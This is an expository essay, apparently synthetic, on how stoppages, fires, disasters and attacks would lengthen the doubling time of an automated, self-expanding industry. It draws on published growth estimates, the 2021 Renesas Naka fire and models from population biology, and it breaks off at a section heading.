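# How random disruptions affect the doubling time of self-expanding industry

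## Growth rates, doubling times and kinds of disruption

In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so physical production grows far faster than it does today. Industry cannot grow this way now because new factories need workers, and factories cannot make workers. If AI systems and robots did all the work, the workforce would be manufactured too, and the pace of growth would depend on how quickly industrial equipment could make more of itself. Several researchers have estimated that, with current production methods, it would double roughly once a year. Their estimates describe an industry that runs more or less steadily, but real factories catch fire, lose power, wait for parts and, in wartime, come under attack. Few researchers have asked directly how much such events would lengthen the doubling time, so an answer has to draw on work about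 growth, supply networks, disasters and the biology of populations in changeable environments.

### How reinvested output compounds

Imagine a factory that makes machines and installs every one of them on its own floor. With 200 machines it turns out twice as many new ones a year as it did with 100. Its growth is always in proportion to its size, and growth of that kind is exponential. Write K for the stock of equipment, b for the new equipment that each unit of stock produces in a year, and w for the fraction of the stock that wears out in a year. The stock then grows by (b − w)K a year, which gives

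K(t) = K(0) × e^(gt), with g = b − w.

The growth rate, g, is a continuous yearly rate, net of wear, so the stock multiplies by e^g in one year. It doubles when e^(gT) = 2, so the doubling time, T, is (ln 2)/g, or about 0.693/g.

Unless stated otherwise, the worked examples use a baseline growth rate of 0.59 a year. This rate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. It applies to plants that are staffed around the clock and reinvest all their output, and it accounts for construction delays. The doubling time is 0.693/0.59 = 1.17 years, or about 14 months. Because the rate is continuous, the stock is 80% larger after a year (e^0.59 = 1.80) and about 365 times its original size after ten years (own calculation). Misreading the rate as 59% growth once a year would give a doubling time of 1.5 years.

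Wear slows growth because some of a factory's output must replace worn-out equipment instead of adding to the stock. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and structures 2 to 4%, according to the official US figures that Binder uses. A factory that loses a tenth of its machines each year must build new ones at a rate of 0.69 per year to grow at 0.59 per year.

The payback time, in which a factory's output adds up to its own value, is a simpler measure that is easy to confuse with the doubling time. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note. From the example of a factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of value a year, they infer that the stock of physical capital could double in a year. But if each new machine started making more machines as soon as it was finished,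 the stock would double in 0.69 years, ignoring wear (own calculation). Wear and construction delays lengthen the doubling time, so one year may still be a fair guess, but a payback time of one year does not by itself imply the growth rate of 0.693 a year that doubling in one year requires.

A whole economy contains hundreds of kinds of equipment, but a single growth rate g can describe it if steelworks, machine shops, robot plants and all other sectors grow in step. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. At that rate, each sector keeps its share of the total. The rate stays constant only while technology stays the same. Forethought notes that if robots became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would double.

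Today's economy has the same machines but grows far more slowly because it reinvests so little of its output. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, and extra factories would stand empty for lack of workers. Automation removes that limit, and Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half of its output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly conclude that automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves.

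### Pauses and destructive losses

A pause is a disruption that stops production for a time but leaves the equipment intact. Suppose that the factory has 100 machines and is growing at the baseline rate when a power cut stops it for a month. When the power returns, the factory resumes growing with the same 100 machines, so it reaches every later size a month late. The delay is slightly longer if idle machines keep ageing, as they do in Binder's model, which depreciates machines at the same yearly rate however hard they work. With wear of 10% a year, a 30-day stop delays the factory by about 35 days (own calculation).

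Suppose a fire destroys 20 of the factory's 100 machines and the other 80 keep running. This is a destructive loss, a disruption that destroys part of the equipment. The time the factory needs to grow back to 100 machines is the logarithm of 100/80 divided by the growth rate g, which is 0.223/0.59 years, or about four and a half months. It stays that far behind an identical factory that had no fire. In general, losing a fraction f of the stock delays growth by ln(1/(1 − f))/g, so losing half the stock delays it by exactly one doubling time.

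Faster growth shortens the delay caused by destruction but has almost no effect on the delay caused by stoppages. At half the baseline growth rate, the same fire would set the factory back nine months instead of four and a half, while the power cut would still delay it by about a month (own calculations). The fire estimates assume that the surviving machines can build whatever was destroyed, which would not be true if the factory lost its only furnace and had just lathes left.

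Actual accidents tend to mix the two. On 19 March 2021, a fire on a production line in the N3 building of the Naka factory, owned by the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, destroyed some equipment and stopped production on the rest. The line restarted 29 days later, on 17 April, at just under 10% of its earlier capacity, according to Renesas' *Update 6 Notice Regarding Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory Naka Factory Fire* (2021). The company then hoped to be back at full capacity by the end of May. Renesas (2021) later reported that the line had reached 88% by then and that the last replacement machine had arrived only on 27 May. Production returned to its earlier level on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021).

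### Frequency, recovery time and availability

The recovery time of 97 days runs from the start of the disruption until production returned to its earlier level. Counting only until the restart would give less than a third of that. Neither figure exactly measures lost production, because the line ran at part capacity for more than two months. If capacity rose linearly between the reported dates, the production lost to the fire was equivalent to about 53 days of complete standstill (own calculation).

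When a growing industry recovers to its earlier output, it is still smaller than it would have been without the disruption. At the baseline growth rate, if a factory takes 97 days to regain its old output, an identical undisturbed factory would by then be 17% larger (own calculation). The gap closes only if the disrupted factory then grows faster than the undisturbed one.

Frequency is the number of disruptions in a year. Together with the average length of a stoppage it determines availability, the share of time in which a plant, or the whole industry, is able to produce. Engineers have a standard vocabulary for this. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes an up state, in which a machine can do its job, from a down state, in which it cannot. Time that passes before anyone notices a fault, or before the paperwork for a repair is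 complete, also lowers availability, so the downtime from a breakdown can be much longer than the repair itself. Over a long period,

A = average running time / (average running time + average downtime).

The formula appeared in Electropedia's *steady state availability* (2015), an entry now marked obsolete. The current counterpart, Electropedia's *steady state unavailability* (2024), gives the complement, which is average downtime divided by the same total. According to both entries, the ratio holds "under certain conditions". A plant that averages eleven months of operation followed by one month of standstill has an availability of 11/12, or 92%. A plant at 10% of capacity, like the Naka line in April 2021, is neither fully running nor fully stopped, and the simplest solution is to count its lost output as equivalent days of complete standstill. If a fire like the one at Naka struck a plant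 once every ten years, an illustrative frequency, its 53 days of standstill would reduce availability to 98.5% (own calculation).

Availability doesn't measure how downtime is distributed. A plant has an availability of 90% whether it stops for 2.4 hours every day, about five weeks every year, or one year in every ten. If a single plant grows steadily whenever it runs, its growth over decades is much the same in all three cases. The cases are very different for its customers, because a day's stock of parts covers the daily stops, but no ordinary stockroom holds enough to cover a lost year.

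### Why growth factors multiply and logarithms add

Long-run growth over good and bad years depends on the geometric average of the yearly growth factors, because growth factors multiply. Suppose that a stock doubles in one year and halves in the next. It goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100, so it has not grown over the two years. The geometric average of the growth factors, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1, which correctly indicates no growth. Their ordinary (arithmetic) average is 1.25, which misleadingly suggests growth of 25% a year.

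Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Doubling the stock adds 0.693 to its logarithm, and halving it subtracts the same amount. For industry, ten years at the baseline rate add 5.9 to the logarithm. If a disaster destroys half of the equipment during the decade, the total is 5.9 − 0.693 = 5.21, or 0.52 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.33 years (own calculation). The timing of the disaster within the decade makes no difference, provided that the growth rate afterwards is the same as before.

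Chance widens the gap between the two averages. In Clark University's teaching exercise *Random multiplicative processes*, a quantity doubles or halves at each step with equal probability. The mean over all histories grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, while the most probable result is no growth. After 20 steps the mean is about 87 times the starting value, but only about 6% of histories end above it (own calculation). A few histories with far more doublings than halvings pull the mean up, so a planner who relied on it would almost always overestimate growth.

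For this reason, the relevant measure is the long-run growth rate, the average growth of the logarithm over a long period, which describes the typical path. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), a paper on the mathematics of repeated bets, states that when the yearly changes in the logarithm are independent and their statistics stay constant, this rate converges with probability one to the expected change in the logarithm. Fluctuations that leave the average growth factor unchanged still lower the rate, by an amount called volatility drag. Biologists found the same effect in animal and plant populations. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain.

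### From one factory to an industry

Separate breakdowns at a thousand plants largely average out across an industry. A correlated shock is a disruption that strikes many sites at the same time, such as an earthquake or a power grid collapse, so its effects do not average out in this way.

Plants also depend on one another. Inputs are complementary when production stops if any one of them is missing. A machine builder with plenty of steel but no electronics ships nothing. The subtitle of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) refers to "weak links" that tame a growth explosion, a phrase based on complementarity.

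Firms guard against both dangers by holding buffers, such as stock, spare equipment or a second supplier, that can bridge a disruption. Renesas used alternative production as a buffer while its Naka line recovered. The drawback in a fast-growing industry is that a spare machine in a warehouse isn't building other machines.

How much breakdowns, shortages, disasters and attacks matter depends on whether, at realistic levels, they would lengthen the doubling time by a few per cent or by a multiple. At the baseline rate, industry would grow about 365-fold in ten years. A doubling time 5% longer would reduce that to about 276-fold, still an industrial explosion, while one twice as long would reduce it to 19-fold (own calculations).

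## What published doubling-time estimates assume about downtime

Growth estimates based on what factories actually produced already include the breakdowns, strikes and shortages that lowered output that year, while estimates based on what factories could produce leave out any stoppages that someone assumed would not happen. The published estimates draw on both, so anyone who simply subtracts disruptions from them may count some stoppages twice and miss others.

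### Factories and robots that pay for themselves

In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value that factories add in a year with the value of the capital they use. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). The ratio is 0.48 a year, so the sector takes about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and labour makes up very roughly half of the cost of producing capital, but Davidson and Hadshar expect day-and-night operation to outweigh the labour cost. Control by very capable AI systems might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. After these adjustments, they estimate a doubling time of roughly one year or less.

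The $2.6 trillion is actual output for 2022, stoppages included, so the two-year figure already accounts for the kinds of disruption American factories had that year. The step from two years to one, however, depends on longer hours and better management, and Davidson and Hadshar make no allowance for machines that fail during the extra hours.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They value a robot's work at six times as much, with a factor of three for working day and night and a factor of two for being more productive than average. At $240,000 a year, a robot that costs $100,000 pays for itself in five months. They think this is too fast, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If manufacturers had to recover that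 cost in one year instead of ten, each robot's share would be ten times as large. Building new factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to one to two years, though savings on human engineers and managers could lower it to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the comparison of value added with capital.

The factor of three leaves room for downtime, although it is not presented that way. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, and three times that is 6,000 hours, or 68% of the year (own calculation). *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a similar calculation but leaves no room for downtime. Binder credits a robot with $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. Neither calculation uses data on how often robots break down.

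Davidson and Hadshar expect initial doubling times of a few years in the real world, as opposed to a thought experiment in which capable robots suddenly appear. They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. Those doubling times already include delays from strikes, shortages and fires, though they also depended on demand for the products.

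Davidson and Hadshar suggest that better technology might eventually bring the doubling time down to a limit of days or weeks. They estimate that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They base the limit on biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both figures are for animals with enough food and no predators or hard winters, so the limit almost necessarily leaves out disruption.

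### From input-output tables to a growth rate

Binder's method is more detailed. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and he uses the 2017 edition with 398 sectors. Other official statistics give the equipment and buildings that each sector needs and how fast they wear out. If nobody consumes anything, all output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

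Here x is the list of sector outputs. A gives the materials and services that each sector uses up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the stock of capital that a dollar of yearly output requires. The last term is the new capital that every sector needs to grow at rate g. Only one mix of sectors can sustain the maximum growth rate, which Binder calls the von Neumann growth rate. An economy with a different mix converges to it in the long run.

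Lost running hours reduce growth by more than their share of the time, because idle machines keep ageing. Suppose that in an economy with a single sector, $1.20 of equipment produces $1 of goods a year, of which 40 cents goes on materials and 10 cents on replacing worn-out machines. The other 50 cents is new equipment, so the growth rate is 0.50/1.20, or 0.42 a year. If the same equipment ran for twice as many hours, it would produce $2 of goods from 80 cents of materials, while replacement would still cost 10 cents. That would leave $1.10 a year for new equipment, so the growth rate would be 0.92, more than twice as high (own calculations). If wear depended on use rather than age, Binder's growth rates would be about 0.025 a year lower with round-the-clock staffing and 0.09 lower with no downtime at all.

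Binder calculates growth at four levels of utilisation, or how fully plants use their equipment. The current level reflects plants' actual output. At full production, plants leave no machine idle during their existing shifts. At the emergency level, they are staffed around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The highest level is a theoretical maximum at which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the emergency level and this maximum, since robots could do maintenance faster than human crews but could not eliminate it.

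The growth rates below come from the May 2026 revision, in which Binder treated robots and computing more realistically and the rates fell moderately. Each row adds one cost to the row above, except the last, which converts the final rates into doubling times.

| Growth rate per year | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
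| Robots and computing added | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Higher mining and energy costs added | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays added | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time in years | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Replacing workers slows growth only a little. Binder adds one sector that makes robots, at $30,000 each, and another that runs data centres. Each server costs $425,000, including its building and power supply, and replaces more than a hundred workers. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at the emergency level would be 0.46 a year before accounting for the remaining costs.

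Binder doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas fields need per unit of output, to account for poorer ores and the cost of replacing fossil fuels with a renewable grid. This may be optimistic, since growth falls to 0.45 a year, even before delays, when he models a fully electrified economy that runs on solar power with four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Factories on such a grid would have to pay for more storage or accept power cuts, and the 0.45 figure includes neither.

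### The cost of construction delays

Equipment that is still on a lorry or in a half-built factory produces nothing. In an economy with one sector, the effect of this waiting time on growth is

g = a·e^(−g·delay),

where a is the growth rate without delay. The economy grows by a factor of e^(g·delay) while new equipment waits to enter service, so when the equipment finally starts work it is a smaller addition to the total. The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more costly, which in turn slows growth. Binder solves the same problem for all his sectors by repeated approximation.

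He assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. A six-month delay corresponds to about a year of building, because materials arrive throughout the work and sit unused for half of that time on average. Structures make up about half of the capital, so the overall average delay is about 3.5 months. With a = 0.70, the one-sector formula then gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the same as the full model (own calculation).

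Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In Binder's results, delays reduce growth by 12% at current utilisation and by 21% at 168 hours a week. When the delay is long compared with the doubling time, making factories more productive raises growth by much less than it raises productivity. With a delay of one year, doubling productivity (a) from 1 to 2 raises the growth rate only from 0.57 to 0.85 (own calculation).

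These delays already include some interruptions. Most factories take one to two years to build today, including time lost to the usual bad weather and late deliveries. But Binder assumes one year, the short end of that range, and in his model every project finishes on schedule. If random hold-ups added three months to the average delay, the baseline growth rate would fall from 0.59 to 0.53 a year and the doubling time would rise from 1.17 to about 1.3 years (own calculation).

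All these figures are based on 2017 production methods. Binder expects considerably faster growth once industry adapts its methods to robots, for example by doing without offices and driver's cabs and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. His later central estimate for such an economy is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, again at the emergency level of utilisation. Growth could also be slower, depending on the country. Assuming free labour and using coarser data, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding two countries with unreliable figures. A correction of a few per cent for disruptions would be small compared with this uncertainty.

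### What emergency capacity includes

The emergency level comes from a survey of American plants that the Census Bureau runs for the Federal Reserve and the Defense Logistics Agency. The Department of Defense uses the results to assess whether US industry could meet demand in a national emergency, according to the Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Instructions for the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2022) define emergency production as the most that a plant could produce for a year or more under national emergency conditions. Respondents must assume that the plant runs as close to 168 hours a week as possible with "minimal downtime", and that labour, materials and utilities are fully available to the plant and its suppliers. They may count machines that would need extensive reconditioning and assume more work by outside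 contractors.

The Census Bureau does not define minimal downtime. Its instructions for full production mention maintenance, repair and cleaning, so the emergency level presumably includes shorter stops for the same work. Taking a shift to replace a worn bearing would count as minimal downtime, but a power failure or a missing shipment of steel would not, because utilities and materials are assumed to be available.

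The word "emergency" is misleading here, because each respondent in effect imagines a disaster that has damaged other plants and not their own. The instructions give natural disasters as an example of emergency conditions because disasters increase demand, partly for goods that damaged plants can no longer make.

Shortages do appear elsewhere in the survey. On the form for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2017), plants can tick a lack of fuel or electricity, insufficient materials, transport problems or a strike as reasons for producing below full capacity. These events lower actual production, but they don't lower Binder's estimate of emergency production as long as output and utilisation refer to the same period. The emergency utilisation rate is actual production divided by emergency production, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology* explains,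 and Binder uses such rates to scale up output. Suppose a plant could make 160 machines in an emergency and normally makes 80, so its utilisation rate is 50%. If a parts shortage cuts production to 40, the rate falls to 25%, and dividing 40 by 25% still gives 160.

The capacity figures are also uncertain. Participation is voluntary, 40 to 45% of plants typically respond, and the U.S. Census Bureau directly measures only sampling error. Probably few respondents have ever run their plants at the emergency level for a year, so most answers must be informed guesses.

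### Why the gap between 0.79 and 1.26 is not all breakdowns

With robots and computing included, growth is 1.26 a year with no downtime and 0.79 a year at the emergency level. For maintenance and routine breakdowns to explain the whole difference, plants staffed around the clock would have to stand idle about a third of the time (own calculation, assuming wear of 10% a year), which seems like a lot for an industry on a war footing.

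Part of the difference comes from working hours. The Census survey covers manufacturing and publishing but not construction, mining or utilities. For these, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Federal Reserve figures on capacity use and official data on weekly hours, which are 40 in construction, 46 in mining and 140 in utilities. Running construction equipment for 168 hours a week instead of 40 multiplies its output by 4.2 with no reduction in breakdowns, and construction accounts for almost a fifth of output in the fastest-growing economy. Binder does not state how much of this increase the emergency level already includes. If it includes little, a large part of the gap comes from construction equipment sitting idle on nights and weekends.

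The ratio of 0.79 to 1.26 is therefore a poor measure of availability. It could make downtime look far more damaging than it is. An automated economy whose construction robots worked at night could grow faster than 0.79 a year, even with realistic maintenance. The emergency level leaves out losses of power or parts, and none of this shows how often plants would have them.

### Random failures, disasters and attacks

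The baseline growth rate of 0.59 a year thus allows for routine maintenance, minor repairs and normal construction times. It makes no allowance for random supply failures, disasters or attacks. Binder mentions catastrophic disruption in *The AI Industrial Explosion* only as a reason why people might save less. He uses the Ramsey model, a standard economic model of saving, in which growth is

(g − ρ)/η.

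Here g is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they grow richer. People who fear a catastrophe have less reason to invest in a future they may not see, so ρ is higher. With η = 1.5, within the usual range of estimates, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce growth from 0.33 to 0.26 a year (own calculation). Fear of a catastrophe can therefore slow growth substantially in this model, but the model doesn't include the factories a catastrophe would destroy.

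Binder's August 2026 article also omits disruptions from the obstacles it discusses. He considers slow adoption, regulation, shortages of natural resources and tasks that are hard to automate, and concludes that none of them is likely to prevent an industrial explosion. He ends with the military power that an automated industry would give its owners, but does not consider what would happen if an enemy attacked the industry.

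The von Neumann growth rate also assumes that an economy's sectors are already in the right proportions. A disaster that destroyed mostly steelworks, or mostly chip plants, would upset those proportions, and rebalancing could take time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that in the transition from today's economy, the first doubling of energy production would take roughly four years and the second about half as long, because the sectors that make capital goods start out too small. This shows that growth can stay below the von Neumann rate for years while the mix adjusts. Four years is not a forecast of recovery time, however, because today's economy is much further from the ideal mix than an automated economy would be after most disasters (machinery would have to grow from 1% of output to 17%).

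A table with 398 sectors can also hide a fragile supplier, because a sector with a handful of irreplaceable plants can look the same in the data as one with thousands of interchangeable workshops. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck for growth. Binder was sceptical but said he might have missed such a bottleneck if it was hidden within a larger sector. His capital figures cover equipment and structures, so stocks of spare chips would be an additional cost.

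The figures for current utilisation come closest to including disruptions, because they start from actual output. They put growth at 0.45 a year and the doubling time at about a year and a half, even though most plants stand idle at night. So the stoppages of an ordinary peacetime year would not by themselves prevent an industrial explosion. This evidence is weaker for an automated industry, because idle hours help plants recover from stoppages. A plant that works one shift can make up a lost day on Saturday, but a plant that already runs around the clock cannot, so it may lose more output from the same stoppage.

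## The view that disruptions cost little more than the time they take

There is a simple argument that disruptions would slow growth only slightly, even in an industry with no idle hours for catching up. If stoppages take up 3% of the time, the doubling time should be about 3% longer. If disasters are rare and the surviving factories can rebuild within months, disasters should hardly change the doubling time. Nobody seems to have made this argument about automated industry in particular, but its parts come from population biology and growth economics, where researchers have long studied exponential growth interrupted by setbacks.

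### Growth that stops and starts

While the industry runs, the logarithm of its stock rises by g a year. During a stoppage it builds nothing and its equipment keeps ageing, so the logarithm falls by d a year, where d is the wear that continues during a stoppage. Over T years the industry runs for A·T years and stands still for (1 − A)·T years. Adding up the gains and losses and dividing by T gives

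long-run growth rate = A·g − (1 − A)·d.

This does not count wear twice, because g allows for wear only while the industry is running.

Suppose that all of industry stops for one month after every three years of running. Its availability is 36/37, or 0.973. Let d be 0.07, towards the low end of the 6 to 12% a year that the depreciation rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* imply for capital that is half equipment and half structures. At the baseline rate, long-run growth is then

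0.973 × 0.59 − 0.027 × 0.07 = 0.572 a year.

The doubling time rises from 1.17 to 1.21 years, or by about two weeks, and the industry grows 305-fold in ten years instead of 365-fold (own calculations). The stoppages add one month to every 36, or 2.8%, and wear brings the increase in doubling time to 3.1%. A fast-growing industry might well choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, but even with d at 0.2 the doubling time would be only 1.22 years.

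Real stoppages would come at irregular times, but, as with a single plant, the long-run growth rate depends only on the share of time they take up. According to *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010), the same is true of populations in changing environments, even if bad periods come in clusters, provided that the environment's statistics stay the same and that a long enough history contains every kind of period in its usual proportion. Over a decade, chance still affects growth a little. If the stoppages in the example came at random, a typical decade would have about three, and fewer than one decade in fifty would have eight or more. Eight stoppages would delay growth by nine months and leave the industry 235 times its original size (own calculations).

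The formula treats industry as a single stock, but industry consists of many kinds of equipment that make one another. *Impacts of Tempo and Mode of Environmental Fluctuations on Population Growth* (Monmarché, Schreiber and Strickler, 2024) analyses populations with several linked groups, such as juveniles and adults, in an environment that switches between states. When the environment switches slowly, long-run growth is close to the time-weighted average of the growth rates in each state, as in the formula for pauses. When it switches quickly, growth approaches the rate the population would have under constant, averaged conditions. These two rates can differ because the mix of groups needs time to adjust after each switch.

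If all of industry stops at once and everything wears at the same rate, the mix stays the same and the formula is exact. A partial stoppage is more complicated. Suppose there are two kinds of factory, each able to build only the other kind, that grow at the baseline rate when both run. If they take turns standing idle, and wear is ignored, growth falls to 0.295 a year when the turns are very short, 0.291 when each lasts a year, and 0.18 when each lasts ten years (own calculations). So the length of the stoppages barely matters unless they are much longer than the doubling time. The example is favourable, however, because the running factories never lack anything the idle ones would have supplied, whereas with complementary inputs they would.

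### Losses that growth makes good

A disaster that destroys 30% of the equipment multiplies the stock by 0.7 and so adds ln 0.7, or −0.357, to its logarithm. If k such events strike in an average year,

long-run growth rate = g + k·ln(1 − loss).

The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so the second term always reduces growth. When losses vary in size, the average of ln(1 − loss) replaces the single logarithm.

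Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how long animal populations survive. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) models a population that grows at a constant rate until it fills its habitat, and random catastrophes that each kill a fixed proportion of the animals. Between catastrophes the logarithm of the population rises in a straight line, and each catastrophe lowers it by the same amount. For a similar model, *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth* (Schlomann, 2018) interprets the catastrophe term, k·ln(1 − loss), as the correction to the long-run growth rate.

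*Economic Growth Under Shocks* (Ermoliev, Ermolieva and Norkin, 2006) gives an economic version. It adds shocks that destroy capital at random times to a standard model in which an economy saves a fixed share of its output. In this model, the average growth of the logarithm of output per head converges, with probability one, to the undisturbed rate minus the frequency of shocks times their average size in logarithms.

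The size of the correction depends on how often disruptions occur and how severe they are. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, estimate that the United States has about a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe each year, with an average loss of about 30% of the capital stock. They inferred these figures from a model economy, not from a count of past disasters, by working out how frequent and severe catastrophes would have to be for the model to match post-war American data on interest rates, share returns, investment and growth. The figures therefore reflect the risks that investors and households seem to have in mind. Capital here includes people's skills as well as machines.

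With these figures the correction is 0.015 × (−0.357), or about −0.005. Growth falls by 0.9%, from 0.590 to 0.585 a year, and the doubling time rises by four days. At a catastrophe rate of 2.7% a year, the top of Pindyck and Wang's range, it would rise by a week. Treating every catastrophe as a loss of exactly 30% slightly understates the effect, because the logarithm gives extra weight to the worst losses. With the power distribution of losses that Pindyck and Wang assume, growth would fall by 1.1%. Adding 30% losses at a rate of 1.5% a year to the monthly stoppages in the earlier example gives a doubling time of 1.22 years (own calculations).

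An average like this can be misleading over a period as short as a decade. At a rate of 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that no catastrophe occurs in ten years and the doubling time does not change. If one 30% loss occurs, the industry ends the decade about 256 times its original size instead of 365 (own calculations).

Many small disasters can do as much harm as one large one. Seven losses of 5% each reduce the stock by about the same factor as a single loss of 30%. The argument that the correction is small therefore depends on the total damage from all destructive events, including minor ones that a study of catastrophes would leave out.

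### Why a fast-growing industry recovers quickly

The baseline economy regrows a 30% loss in 0.357/0.59 years, or about seven months. An economy growing at 2 to 3% a year takes 12 to 18 years. If the loss happens during a given year, the baseline economy still ends that year 26% larger than it began, while an economy with 2.5% growth ends it 28% smaller (own calculations).

So a risk that is minor for a fast-growing economy can be serious for a slow one. The correction is 0.005 for both, but that is about a fifth of the slow economy's growth rate of 0.025 and would lengthen its doubling time from 28 to 35 years (own calculation). Someone whose intuitions about disasters come from today's economy would probably overestimate how much the same disasters would slow an industrial explosion.

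This comparison slightly understates how quickly today's economy can recover, because it can rebuild faster than its ordinary growth rate. Countries have often recovered from wars surprisingly fast, partly because the survivors kept their skills and could consume less for a while to rebuild. An economy that already reinvests everything cannot speed up its recovery by consuming less.

The industry could recover in seven months even if a new factory takes a year to build, because the baseline rate already includes construction delays, and a fast-growing industry always has a large amount of equipment on order and many factories half finished. If a disaster destroyed 30% of the working equipment but spared everything under construction, the industry would return to its old size in about six months. If it destroyed 30% of the unfinished projects as well, recovery would take seven months (own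 calculations, using the one-sector delay formula and an average delay of 3.5 months). At the growth rates of 1 to 2 a year that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for an industry adapted to robots, a 30% loss would take two to four months to regrow.

Because growth is exponential, even very large losses cause limited delays. Losing 99% of the equipment delays growth by less than eight years, provided that the remaining 1% includes every kind of plant needed to rebuild the rest. To stop the baseline economy from growing, a 30% loss would have to strike about every seven months, before the industry had recovered from the previous one (own calculations). The delay depends on the logarithm of the fraction that survives, so it grows without limit as the loss approaches 100% and nothing is left to grow.

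### What critics dispute

The argument assumes that stoppages are short and rare, that repair does not slow down when damage is widespread, and that the yearly risk of disaster does not rise with growth. The first assumption can be tested mainly with data on actual breakdowns and disasters. The formula for pauses also applies to long stoppages, but their effect is no longer small. The doubling time would double if industry stood idle 45% of the time (own calculation). The assumptions about repair and risk face more fundamental objections.

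The seven-month recovery assumes that each surviving factory can build as much after the disaster as before. That is plausible if a fire destroys one plant among thousands, since the others can supply whatever it needs. It is much less plausible if an earthquake or a war damages the power grid, the ports and the makers of spare parts together. Critics who stress complementary inputs would then expect intact factories to stand idle too. Pindyck and Wang consider catastrophes that also make the remaining capital more expensive to operate.

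Slower repair after rare catastrophes would not change the result much. Suppose that after each 30% loss, industry grew at half its usual rate until it regained its old size. Recovery would take 14.5 months, and at a catastrophe rate of 1.5% a year, long-run growth would fall by 1.8% instead of 0.9%. To reduce growth by a tenth, each catastrophe would have to delay industry by almost seven years. Slow repair does more damage after common disruptions because the extra delays occur more often (own calculations).

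A lasting reduction in the growth rate is a greater threat than a slow recovery. In one model from *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations* (2026), a population's fertility declines as catastrophes recur, until too few are born to replace the dead and the average growth of the population's logarithm becomes negative. The industrial equivalent might be the loss of a rare material or of a manufacturing process that nobody can restore. If a disaster permanently reduced the baseline growth rate by a tenth, within about six years this would set industry back more than the immediate loss of 30% of its equipment (own calculation).

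Critics also dispute that the yearly risk stays constant as industry grows. The formula expresses each loss as a share of the stock, so the damage in dollars can rise, but the formula holds only if that share and the number of disasters a year stay the same on average. Ermoliev and colleagues attribute the rise in disaster losses largely to the clustering of valuable property in risky places. In a version of their model where the average loss varies with the size of the economy, growth can stall at a size where expected losses cancel it out. They call this a trap, and in that version the economy ends up in a trap with probability one unless outside help pushes it past.

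Much depends on whether disasters occur at a fixed rate per year or become more frequent as growth speeds up. Earthquakes would not become more frequent if factories doubled every year instead of every 28 years. Accidents with untested equipment might, and so might attacks by rivals who fear being overtaken. The baseline economy grows 24 times as fast as one with 2.5% growth. If it had as many catastrophes per doubling as the slower economy, it would face a 30% loss about once every three years, and its doubling time would be 1.49 years instead of 1.19 (own calculations).

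## The view that disruptions can slow growth severely

If one plant stops and the others carry on, the industry loses little more time than the stoppage lasts. But a plant that fails to deliver can stop its customers, which then fail to deliver to theirs. Damage can also occur faster than it can be repaired. Economists have modelled both problems, and in some of their models output collapses after a small change in conditions. These models describe ordinary economies, so applying them to an industry growing at 0.59 a year takes some extra arithmetic.

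### When every input is needed

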